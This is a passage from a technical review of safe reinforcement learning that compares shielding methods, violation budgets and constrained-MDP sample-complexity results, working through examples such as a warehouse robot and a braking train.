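*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robots whose physical properties, such as mass and friction, change between episodes without the agent being told. The method uses a set of neural networks, each representing one pattern of movement. It predicts the robot's next state from a weighted sum of these patterns, using the weights that best fit the robot's recent steps. On a slippery floor the weights change, so the predictions adapt without retraining.

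The shield then adds a margin for error using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to estimate how wrong the next prediction might be. For a failure rate of 2% and 499 past errors, the basic method takes the 490th smallest error as the margin. Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the margin as conditions change. The shield allows an action only if the predicted position is far enough from danger to leave this margin. If none of the sampled actions passes, the shield picks the one with the best safety score.

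They trained two simulated robots on four tasks, with three runs each, then tested them with physical properties outside the training range and with more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training penalty for actions likely to lead to violations. During training, the combination had lower violation rates than six other methods and still earned competitive rewards, even though the other methods were given the hidden properties. It also had the best overall balance of safety and reward in the tests. The shield had to check actions on only 7% to 29% of steps, because the robot was too far from any hazard on the rest. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run.

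The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. It limits the average share of unsafe steps to 2% plus 98% of a term that covers situations where the shield finds no safe action. The limit is therefore 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000 if that term is zero and 69 if it is 5%, so the guarantee is no use for a robot that cannot survive a single collision.

The predictions also depend on data from 1,000 earlier episodes of 1,000 steps each. An agent already trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm without safety constraints, collected these data. That agent may have committed many violations while it learned, and the comparison does not count them. Unlike ADVICE, though, the method does not need those violations. A careful human driver could in principle have supplied the data.

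### Starting from a safety proof

The early data matter less if the shield starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as it learns. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. An expert writes the equations of motion but leaves some quantities unknown, such as how strongly the train responds to its controls. The expert then proves that the train can always stop in time if the unknown quantities lie within certain bounds.

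Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the shield can rely on the brakes to slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is the speed and b the braking rate, so the shield must leave 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres. If measurements show that the braking rate is at least 0.8, the distance falls to 250 metres and the train can keep its speed for another 150 metres. These measurements can come from ordinary braking, without the train overrunning the stopping point.

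The remaining risk comes from noise in the measurements. Whenever the program tightens a bound, there is a small probability that the new bound is wrong. The program subtracts this probability from a total budget, typically something like one in a million. Suppose it allots one in ten million to an update, and measurements of the braking rate have a standard deviation of 0.1. It then needs a margin of 0.52 with a single measurement but only 0.052 with the average of 100. If too little of the budget remains, the program keeps the old bound.

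The agent can learn how best to use this budget, but it has to choose its measurements without looking at their values. Otherwise it could keep only the ones that made the brakes look good. It also cannot reuse an observation for a later decision.

This trade-off differs from the one Jansen and colleagues proposed. The agent accepts a small risk of believing something false in exchange for more freedom to act, and it never has to try an action that the shield classifies as dangerous. However, the proof covers only what the expert put into the model, and the initial bounds have to be good enough for the train to stop.

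### Keeping a way back to safety

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the proof about the whole system with a backup controller, a simple program that can keep the system safe indefinitely from certain states. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took that action and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the system would stay safe and return to one of those states within a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

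The predictions come from Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. With little data, the range of possible outcomes is wide, so the shield should intervene often. As the models improve, the agent gets more freedom.

Goodall and Belardinelli claim that their method allows "unrestricted exploration" without compromising safety. The exploration is unrestricted only inside the learned models, where the agent can practise dangerous actions without harming anything. The shield still restricts its actions in the real environment. The models are likely to be least accurate in places the shield has kept the agent away from, so practising in the models may teach the agent little about those places.

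They tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. For comparison, they trained agents with PPO-Lag, which adds an adjustable penalty for violations to PPO. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the probability of staying safe at the end of training:

| Task | Recovery-based shield | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill without hitting a wall behind it | 91.3; 1.000 | 73.2; 0.884 |
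| Move a cart at a target speed while balancing a pole | 30.7; 1.000 | 171.0; 0.811 |
| Reach a target past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9; 1.000 | 34.2; 0.000 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 1,000; 1.000 | 624; 0.000 |

At the end of training, the shielded agent had a safety probability of 1.000 in all ten tasks, though it sometimes earned much less reward. But Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations early in training, while the models were still inaccurate, and their guarantee applies only once the models' estimates of uncertainty are reliable. Even after training, the policy was unsafe without the shield.

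The hopping robot shows how much depends on the backup controller. The shield intervened at every step, so the agent's policy never controlled the robot, which earned the maximum reward for staying upright but apparently nothing for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the difficulty of finding a good backup controller and a large enough set of safe states for such a complex system. They had also computed the controller from the simulator's dynamics, so they still needed a model of the robot before training.

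### What the engineer has to know

The five methods differ in what they learn, what makes them adjust the shield, and what they need at the start:

| Method | What it learns | What adjusts the shield | What it needs at the start | Does it need violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues | A simplified MDP | A new model every 1,000 episodes | Definition of a violation and the relevant features | Yes |
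| Bethell and colleagues | Which actions resemble past crashes | A change in the recent crash rate | A signal that a violation has occurred | Yes, before protection starts |
| Kwon and colleagues | How the robot currently moves | Recent movements and prediction errors | A measure of danger and 1,000 earlier episodes | No, but the earlier data may include some |
| Feng and colleagues | Tighter bounds on unknown quantities | New measurements | A proved model with safe initial bounds | No |
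| Goodall and Belardinelli | How the system moves, with uncertainty | More data on its movements | A safe region and a backup controller | No, but some occurred early on |

None of the methods that avoid violations can discover a danger nobody has described. Suppose part of the warehouse floor is too weak to carry the robot. A shield that measures danger by the distance to obstacles would treat that area as open space. Its predictions would be accurate until the floor gave way, so its margin for error would give no warning. ADVICE could learn to avoid the weak area only after the robot had fallen through, and only if the robot's sensors could distinguish that area from the rest of the floor.

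## Do small permitted risks add up to a large one?

Most of the shields described so far evaluate each decision separately, assuming the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the shield may allow another risk at each later step, so the agent never has to act that safely.

Heck and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP that works like a three-stage journey. In each of the first two stages, the agent can choose a safe action or a shortcut with a 10% risk of a violation. In the last stage, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The total risk is 10% for an agent that takes neither shortcut and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% for one that takes both.

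A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both shortcuts. In the first stage, the shortcut has an action risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, which is less than twice the lowest possible risk of 10%. The calculation is the same in the second stage because it leaves out the risk the agent has already run. With ten optional shortcuts instead of two, the shield would still calculate 19% each time, but taking all ten would bring the total risk to 1 − 0.9^11 ≈ 69%.

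A different threshold doesn't help. Suppose the total limit ν is 20%, and one shortcut stays within it but two exceed it. For any δ up to about 0.53, the shield allows every shortcut, and for any higher value it blocks them all. An absolute limit θ also allows either every shortcut or none, with the switch at 19%. To allow exactly one shortcut, a shield has to keep track of the risks the agent has already taken.

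### One path and many

Even a shield with a perfect memory can't always enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with a safe agent. Heck and colleagues prove this with a very small MDP. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to the north or south hall of a warehouse. Each hall has a safe route and a dangerous route that always ends in a collision, and the limit on the total risk of a collision is 50%. A robot that would take the dangerous route in only one hall is safe by this standard, while one that would take it in both always collides.

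Suppose the robot arrives in the north hall and chooses the dangerous route. The shield must allow or block that route without information about what the robot would have done in the south hall. If it blocks the route, it interferes with a robot that would have taken the safe route in the south hall and so was within the limit. If it allows the route, it must always block the dangerous route in the south hall, since otherwise a robot that chooses the dangerous route in both halls would always collide. But then it interferes with a robot that chooses the dangerous route only in the south hall and so was also within the limit.

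This is difficult because the limit applies across every path the robot could have taken, while the shield has information about only one of them. The proof covers every limit between 0 and 100%. For example, suppose the limit is 1% and a run has a 0.5% chance of an unavoidable violation at the start and a 1% chance of reaching the two halls. The total risk then stays within the limit only if the robot collides in at most half of its visits to the halls, which is the same problem as before.

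The problem disappears when the risk limit is zero, because the shield can block every avoidable risk without considering other paths. A classical shield then keeps every policy safe and does not change policies that are already safe. The conflict between these two goals comes from allowing some risk, and a cleverer rule for single decisions would not remove it.

The proof applies to shields that work with any agent and observe its choices only as it makes them. A shield that could inspect the agent's whole policy before the run could calculate the total risk and intervene only if it was too high. If the agent was still learning, the shield would have to repeat the calculation every time the policy changed.

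### Assuming the best or the worst about the agent

A shield can't determine what the agent would have done elsewhere, so it has to rely on an assumption. Heck and colleagues define two shields based on opposite assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk on the path the agent did take:

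Σ_k (probability of reaching step k) × (risk of the choice at step k − lowest risk at step k)

The shield allows a choice if this sum is no more than ν minus the lowest possible total risk. In the three-stage journey with a limit of 20%, the sum can be at most 10 percentage points. The first shortcut adds 9. The agent reaches the second stage with probability 0.9, so another shortcut there would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points and bring the sum to 17.1. The shield blocks it, which keeps the total risk at 19%, within the limit.

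The same shield fails completely in the two halls. The dangerous route in the north hall adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, which is exactly the limit, so the shield allows it. It allows the dangerous route in the south hall for the same reason, so a reckless robot always collides. With ten equally likely halls and a limit of 10%, the robot could collide on every run. The more ways a run can turn out, the less probable each path is, and the more danger the shield permits on it. Random choices by the agent have the same effect, because they also make each path less probable.

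The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on every path it did not take. It starts from the worst possible total risk and allows a risky choice only once the agent's earlier choices have reduced that total to ν or less. In the three-stage journey, the worst total is 27.1%, so the agent must reduce it by 7.1 points. Taking the safe action in the first stage lowers it by 8.1 points, and the shield then allows the shortcut in the second stage. But it never allows the shortcut in the first stage, although an agent that took only that one would have the same total risk of 19%. In the two halls, it blocks both dangerous routes and uses none of the 50% allowance.

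The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that some safe policy could have made the choices so far. The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit, but it may block a safe policy for as long as an unsafe one could have made the same choices. Heck and colleagues compare the two to presuming the agent innocent and presuming it guilty.

These assumptions are about the agent, in an MDP whose probabilities are known. An optimistic-estimate shield instead uses optimistic estimates of the environment's unknown probabilities. A shield could combine cautious assumptions about one with optimistic assumptions about the other.

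### Gaining freedom between episodes

A less wasteful shield would, for example, allow the dangerous route in the north hall and always block it in the south hall. This shield keeps every policy within the limit, and it could not allow any more policies without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. A saturated shield always exists, and there are usually many. Another one for the two halls would let the robot take the dangerous route half the time in each.

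They have no algorithm that finds a saturated shield directly, but they can build towards one from a log of the agent's choices. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then considers each logged choice along with the history that led to it. It adds the choice to the shield if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow is still within ν, and otherwise leaves it blocked.

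The online version does this while the agent is acting. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions. At the end of each episode, the program adds the choices the agent proposed that fit within the limit. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow it from the next episode on. The shield stays fixed during each episode and satisfies the limit, so the agent's risk is at most ν in every episode, including the first.

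Updating the shield at every step would let an acceptable choice go ahead at once, but it breaks the guarantee in the two halls. When the robot is in the north hall and proposes the dangerous route, the program checks the enlarged shield, finds a total risk of 50%, and allows the route. If chance had sent the robot to the south hall, the program would also have found a total risk of 50% and allowed the dangerous route there. Each updated shield is safe on its own, but the robot collides whichever hall it enters. With updates only between episodes, the program would have to choose one hall for the dangerous route, and the next shield would apply that choice in both halls.

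The result also depends on the order of the log, because choices added early use up the allowance for later ones. This is awkward for a learning agent, whose first choices are usually its least informed. If the robot first proposes the dangerous route in situations where taking it brings no benefit, the shield may never allow a risk that would have been useful. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early choices with another shield.

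### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four simulations. In one, an agent crosses a slippery corridor beside a pit. In another, it manages a device's power to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries on a smaller and a larger grid. The researchers used a greedy agent that disregarded safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that chose at random.

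The table covers the greedy agent. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

| Task and total limit | No shield | Classical | Additive | Optimistic | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10.1%; 21% | 10.0%; 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 16.1%; 100% | 4.7%; 84% |
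| Smaller drone grid, 5% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 0.1%; 21% | 23.4%; 81% | 4.9%; 25% |
| Larger drone grid, 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 58.6%; 97% | 19.7%; 73% |

The online shield stayed within the limit and usually gave the agent more freedom than the classical shield, though the gain was slight on the smaller drone grid. The additive shield, a simpler rule with no guarantee, was unpredictable. It blocked as much as the classical shield in the corridor and nothing in power management. On the larger drone grid, it allowed more choices than the online shield and led to fewer violations.

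The optimistic shield exceeded the limit by a wide margin in both drone tasks. Its figure for power management is too low, because the shield blocked almost nothing there and the risk should have been close to the 47.9% without a shield. The difference probably arises because Heck and colleagues tested the optimistic and online shields in simulated runs of 50 steps, while they calculated the other figures with a model checker. The online shield's 4.7% may be too low for the same reason.

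Every task had a risk-free policy, so the δ-shield behaved like the classical shield whatever the value of δ. The pessimistic shield was also about as strict as the classical one.

The random agent gained much less from the online shield. On the smaller drone grid, the online shield allowed about 72% of the agent's choices whether the limit was 1% or 20%, no more than the classical shield did. This is probably because the online shield allows a risky choice only after a particular history, and a random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly. An agent that is still exploring could have the same problem.

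Heck and colleagues also built a version that decides only by the current state. With a limit of 20%, it allowed 81% of the random agent's choices at a risk of 2.7%. In other cases it was much stricter than the version with memory. On the larger grid, for example, it gave the greedy agent no more freedom than the classical shield.

These experiments are good evidence that a shield can keep total risk within a limit without blocking every risky action. They don't show whether the extra freedom helps an agent learn, because the three agents' policies were fixed in advance.

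### Dividing a violation budget

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids guessing about other paths by making the agent decide beforehand how much risk it will take on each. The shield keeps a violation budget, which starts at the total limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also sets a budget v(s′) for every state s′ that could follow. The shield allows the choice if

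Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≤ y

where y is the current budget. Each next state has to receive at least the lowest risk achievable from there, and a violation has to receive 1. When the environment moves to its next state, the budget assigned to that state becomes the current one.

In the two halls, the robot starts with a budget of 50%. It can assign 100% to the north hall and nothing to the south hall, or the reverse, or 50% to each. It must choose before it knows which hall it will enter, and the choice binds it in both. This gives the shield the information it lacked in Heck's proof, so it can enforce the limit without ruling out either safe policy.

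In the three-stage journey with a limit of 20%, an agent that takes the first shortcut must set aside 0.1 × 1 for a possible violation. Even if nothing goes wrong, this leaves at most 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 11.1% for the second stage, too little for another shortcut, which would need 19%.

The budget can also rise during a run. Suppose the warehouse robot has a total limit of 3% and takes the short corridor, where it meets the fork-lift with probability 0.1. It can assign a budget of 30% to the case where it meets the fork-lift and 0% to the case where the corridor is clear, since 0.1 × 30% = 3%. If it meets the fork-lift, its budget rises from 3% to 30%, so it can reverse at a risk of 20%. A fixed limit of 3% on every decision would have blocked both of its options at that point.

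When the transition probabilities are unknown, the shield estimates a range for each from samples, and the risk budget must cover the most dangerous probabilities in those ranges. With the ranges in the earlier fork-lift example, the risk of entering the short corridor could be as high as 4.5%, so a shield with a 3% limit would block it until more samples narrowed the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield accepts stays within the total limit, both during and after training. The researchers chose the ranges so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true probabilities. They also proved that as the estimates improve, the best reward available under the shield approaches the best that any safe policy can earn, as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit in the worst case.

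They tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. Before training, they drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With few samples, the robust shield kept the agent well within the limit, but the agent earned less reward. With more samples, the reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the probability ranges so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit, so training could not begin.

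For comparison, they built shields from point estimates, which simply use the observed frequencies. The agent often earned a high reward with these shields, but it frequently broke the limit when samples were small or moderate. Enforcing a total limit reliably therefore depends on how reliable the probabilities are. The safety measurements were fairly coarse, with 15 episodes per evaluation and three training runs per configuration. A policy with a 5% risk of a violation in each episode would complete 15 episodes without one almost half the time.

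All the samples came from a simulator that the researchers could start in any state, so the robust shield could not get stuck for lack of data. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover the risks of collecting the data, which a robot without a simulator would have to take itself.

*ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that uses a budget without a model. It relies on a critic, a function learned from experience that estimates the future safety cost of each action. The budget holds up to an error of

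γΔ / (1 − γ)

where Δ is the critic's error and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later costs count. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 becomes a possible excess of 0.099. The excess shrinks to zero as the critic improves, so the guarantee is weakest early in training, when the agent explores most.

### Changing the budget during training

Small risks can add up over many episodes even when each episode has a limit. An agent allowed a 5% chance of a violation per episode can have 50 expected violations in 1,000 training episodes. When the environment stayed the same, Feng and colleagues instead set a limit for the whole of training, allowing a probability of 0.001 that any of the shield's learned bounds would be wrong. In experiments where the environment changed between episodes, they allowed one in ten million per episode, which adds up to 0.001 over 10,000 episodes. They also found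 that allowing a very large probability of error could lead to crashes.

A designer can also vary the budget during training. The original claim suggests starting with a generous budget and shrinking it later. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) proposed the reverse in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. Their method, Simmer, starts with a strict budget and gradually raises it to its final value.

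Simmer's budget limits safety costs, such as a point for every moment a robot spends in a hazardous area, and the robot has to track how much of the budget remains. In one example from Sootla and colleagues, two routes to a goal cross. Each route is within the budget, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed it. The robot can't determine from its position alone which route will keep it within the budget, so they add the remaining budget to the state.

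They started with a strict budget because they had observed that smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training. Their explanation is that the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and that it does less damage in the process if its budget is small. A fixed schedule could not respond if costs got out of hand, so they designed two ways to adjust it:

- A controller compares the actual cost with the scheduled budget after each round of training. It raises the budget if the cost is lower and cuts it if the cost is higher, with a cap on each change. It also takes account of earlier differences, so that small errors don't persist.
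- A second learning algorithm chooses whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. It receives the highest reward for raising the budget when the agent is well within it and for lowering the budget when the agent is well over.

Both respond to evidence about safety, whereas iterative weakening responds to stalled reward. In experiments with a simulated pendulum and with robots navigating around hazards, Simmer tended to make training safer. It also made training more stable and improved performance when the limit applied to the average cost.

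This counts against having an agent take its risks as early as possible, but it doesn't justify a budget of zero. Sootla and colleagues expect an agent without a model to visit unsafe states while it learns, and they assume it can complete the task at every budget on the schedule. If the strictest budget ruled out every route to the goal, the agent would learn little until the budget rose.

Cost budgets and violation budgets also count different things. If only collisions incur a cost, an agent that takes a 10% risk of collision ten times and happens to avoid one each time has used none of its cost budget, though each risk would have counted against a violation budget.

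*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reduces this problem by giving a simulated car a risk budget, which the car uses up by coming too close to other cars. At each step, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left in the episode and blocks any action that would use more than that share. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, for example, an action can use up to 0.1. The shield lowers this limit further when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

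Tomashevskiy describes the shield as becoming stricter as the car uses up its budget. But if the shield always finds an action within the limit, the formula alone cannot make it stricter than it was at the start, and only the adjustment for traffic does. A car that uses its full 0.1 on the first step has 9.9 left for 99 steps, so the limit stays at 0.1. If it uses nothing for 50 steps, the limit doubles to 0.2, and if it has used nothing by the last step, a single action can use the whole budget of 10. A car that starts carefully can therefore take a very dangerous action at the end and still stay within its budget.

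In four driving tasks with varying traffic, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The largest reduction was on a racetrack, from 8.6% to 0.3%, and the smallest was at an intersection, from 4.5% to 0.7%. The experiments compared the shielded policy only with the same policy without a shield. A shield with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the results don't show how much the budget contributed.

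A very small budget can be hard to keep to. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a budget-aware shield at a range of cost budgets in five environments. Most of the agent's budget violations occurred when the budget was close to zero, because even small leftover costs then exceeded it. Methods can also gain different amounts from the same budget. In one environment, with a budget of about 1, the agent earned a return of more than 40, while a rival method earned less than 10 because it left much of the budget unused.

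### Danger beyond the next few steps

A budget can't account for a danger that the shield's risk calculation leaves out. In the crossroads task, for instance, a shield that calculated risk only 75 steps ahead missed most of the danger on a 100-step road. Similarly, accelerating towards a green light causes no immediate problem, but the car may be going too fast to stop when the light turns red.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the lookahead by assessing the safety of whole manoeuvres, called options. In the paper's simulated city, an option is a drive to the next intersection in a given direction. Its safety is the probability that every step is safe. If an option takes ten steps and each is 99% safe, the option is only 0.99^10 ≈ 90% safe.

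The shield learns these probabilities from experience, so it doesn't need a model of how the car moves. It has a rule that gives the safety of a single step, based on sensors for the four neighbouring cells. After each step, it updates its estimate for the option:

safety of the option = safety of this step × safety of the rest of the option

If the option ends after this step, the last factor is 1. The estimates gradually carry information about a distant danger back to the start of the manoeuvre, where the agent can still choose another direction.

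The shield makes dangerous options less likely instead of blocking them. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent would otherwise be equally likely to choose an option that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe, it will choose the dangerous one 10% of the time. Its risk for that decision is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, almost twice the safer option's 10%.

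One of the two test maps had pedestrians on the shortest route during school hours. At each step, the car also had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move, whatever the agent chose. A shield that looks one step ahead lets the car approach the pedestrians and then favours stopping when they are in the next cell. By then, the car has a 30% chance of carrying on into them.

On this map, the agent with the option shield had 75% fewer violations during training than one with a one-step shield, and it learned an almost optimal policy. When the researchers trained the safety estimates beforehand, the reduction was 98%. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the experience used for the estimates could have included violations. The two agents also differed in more than their shields, since the one with the one-step shield chose single moves instead of options. But options alone don't explain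 the improvement, because the shield also reduced violations by about 80% compared with agents that used the same options and received penalties for unsafe behaviour.

The other map was larger, and the agent had to take a long detour to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, the pedestrians. The agent with the one-step shield had few violations there but never learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option shield learned the task and had 87% fewer violations than an agent that used options without a shield.

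Ascari and colleagues assume that someone has already defined suitable options, and they tested the method only in this simulated city. The estimates cover risk only until the end of each option, so an option can look safe even if it takes the car to an intersection from which every road is dangerous. The shield also doesn't account for the risk already taken in earlier options, so a trip of twenty options with a 2% risk each would have a total risk of about 33%.

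## How much learning does a tolerated violation buy?

A violation budget limits the risk of a run, but somebody has to choose the limit. A slightly looser limit may be worth accepting if it lets the agent learn much faster. Most theorems about this trade-off use a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping a second quantity, the expected cost of an episode, below a limit.

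Suppose the warehouse robot loses points only for travel time, 10 in the short corridor and 40 in the long one, and each collision has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.001 in the long corridor. In the short one, it is 0.02 if the robot reverses whenever it meets the fork-lift. If the limit on expected cost is 0.01, the robot cannot take the short corridor on every trip, but always taking the long one wastes time. The best policy randomly chooses the short corridor on about 47% of trips, which brings the expected cost to 0.01 and the average loss to about 26 points.

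The safest policy here is to take only the long corridor. Its expected cost is 0.009 below the limit, and this margin is called the Slater constant, ζ. A small ζ means even the safest policy barely meets the limit.

### Expected cost and the probability of a violation

If a trip ends at the first collision and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost equals the probability of a collision. Otherwise the two can differ. A robot that has one collision on 5% of its trips has an expected cost of 0.05, and so does a robot that has five collisions on 1% of its trips. The cost may also measure something other than accidents, such as time spent near a forklift, in which case a limit on it implies no particular probability of a collision.

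Papers on constrained MDPs also use the word "violation" differently. A policy violates the constraint if its expected cost is above the limit, and the size of the violation is the excess. An algorithm with "zero violation" can therefore still have accidents. If the limit is an expected 0.01 collisions per trip, a robot exactly at the limit has about ten collisions in 1,000 trips but no constraint violation.

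### The price of a policy that never exceeds the limit

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may earn up to ε less than the best policy within the limit, and may also exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still earn up to ε less but may not exceed the limit at all. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

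relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Strictness therefore multiplies the requirement by 1 / ((1 − γ)²ζ²).

The algorithm has only estimates of the costs, so it has to aim below the limit to be sure of meeting it. To aim lower by Δ, it can mix the best policy with the safest one, whose cost is ζ below the limit, so the safest policy needs a share of at most Δ/ζ. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the mixture loses at most Δ / (ζ(1 − γ)). To keep this loss below ε, Δ can be no more than ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the cost estimates have to be at least that accurate. An estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many samples, so the number of samples required has (1 − γ)ζ squared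 in its denominator.

For example, with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the relaxed formula gives 1.6 million samples. The margin ζ can be at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If ζ is 1, the strict formula gives 160 million samples, a hundred times as many. If ζ is 0.1, it gives 16 billion.

These totals are useful only for comparison, because the constants are large. The conditions in the paper's proof sketches imply sample sizes thousands of times higher, and the constant is about forty times as large for the strict version as for the relaxed one. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest constrained MDPs, no algorithm can improve on the strict formula except in constants and logarithmic factors. Easier problems may need far fewer samples.

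Learning takes a hundred times as much data only when the policy must be both certain to meet the limit and almost as good as the best. In the warehouse, an engineer could set the limit at 0.009, use the relaxed method with a tolerance of 0.001, and get a policy that stays within 0.01. The robot would then take the short corridor on 42% of trips instead of 47%, and would lose an extra 1.6 points per trip on average. An engineer who can accept that loss avoids collecting most of the extra data that strictness requires.

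The theorem also concerns a different trade-off from the one Jansen and colleagues proposed, because the designer needs less data for learning but accepts more risk later. All the samples come from a simulator, so nobody is at risk while the algorithm learns. The tolerated excess is in the final policy, which may be above the limit every time somebody uses it.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, extend the comparison to agents that learn by acting. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility, which is (H/ζ)² times as many. The relaxed figure matches the best possible for an MDP with no constraint. The strict guarantee again covers only the policy the algorithm returns. The algorithm is designed to underestimate costs while exploring, so the policies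 it tries may exceed the limit. For systems that run indefinitely and aim for a high average reward, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also gives a sample requirement under strict feasibility that grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

### Exceeding the limit while learning

Researchers usually track two totals over K episodes of learning. Reward regret is the sum of how much less each episode's policy earns than the best policy within the limit. Cumulative constraint violation is the sum of how far each episode's policy exceeds the limit.

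*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) assumes only that some policy meets the limit; the agent does not have to know which. Before each episode, its algorithm, OptCMDP, considers every constrained MDP that fits the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. An optimistic-estimate shield uses the same optimism. With high probability, total lost reward and total constraint violation both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the bound on total violation were 100 after 10,000 episodes, it would be about 200 after 40,000, so the bound on the average per episode would halve from 0.01 to 0.005.

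An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot entirely avoid violating safety constraints. As Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, it cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it at least once. Algorithms that never violate the constraints therefore need a safe policy to start from.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the agent a policy whose expected cost is known and below the limit. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, overestimates the cost of anything unfamiliar. It follows only the known policy until it has enough data that even its overestimate of that policy's cost is below the limit. It can then also use slightly different policies. With high probability, no policy it uses has an expected cost above the limit.

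The margin is what allows the agent to explore. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that the long corridor has a risk of 0.1%, has never tried the short one, and has a limit of 1%. Even if it assumes that the short corridor always ends in a collision, it can go that way on about one trip in 111 and stay within the limit on average. As it gathers evidence, it can go more often:

| Highest risk the short corridor could have | Share of trips on which the robot may take it |
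|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 2% (the true risk) | 47% |

The robot therefore doesn't get stuck on its familiar route, as it could with a robust shield. But a "zero-violation" algorithm can accept risks early. Its limit applies to the average over the robot's random choice, so the risk could be very high on the rare trips into the short corridor, and the limit does little to protect a driver who is there on one of those trips. Exploration is also slow at first, since the robot would need about 1,100 trips at the initial rate to try the corridor ten times.

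The bound on OptPess-LP's reward regret is

H³√(S³AK) / m

plus a term that doesn't grow with K, again apart from constants and logarithms. This is H/m times the comparable bound for OptCMDP. Because average regret falls with the square root of the number of episodes, a bound H/m times as large takes (H/m)² times as many episodes to reach the same average. For episodes of 10 steps and a margin of 1, that is a hundred times as many. The multiplier has the same form as the one Liu, Li and Yang found for strict feasibility, although here it pays for safety during learning as well.

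### How much of the delay is necessary?

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, found that OptPess-LP was so pessimistic in practice that it kept using the known policy for long periods. Their own algorithm, DOPE, still overestimates costs, but it is optimistic about both rewards and the transition probabilities. This gives the agent more reason to explore within the limit and reduces the bound on reward regret by a factor of √S. DOPE also needs a safe policy with a known cost, which it follows for roughly the first

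S²AH⁴ / m²

episodes. Halving the margin makes this phase four times as long.

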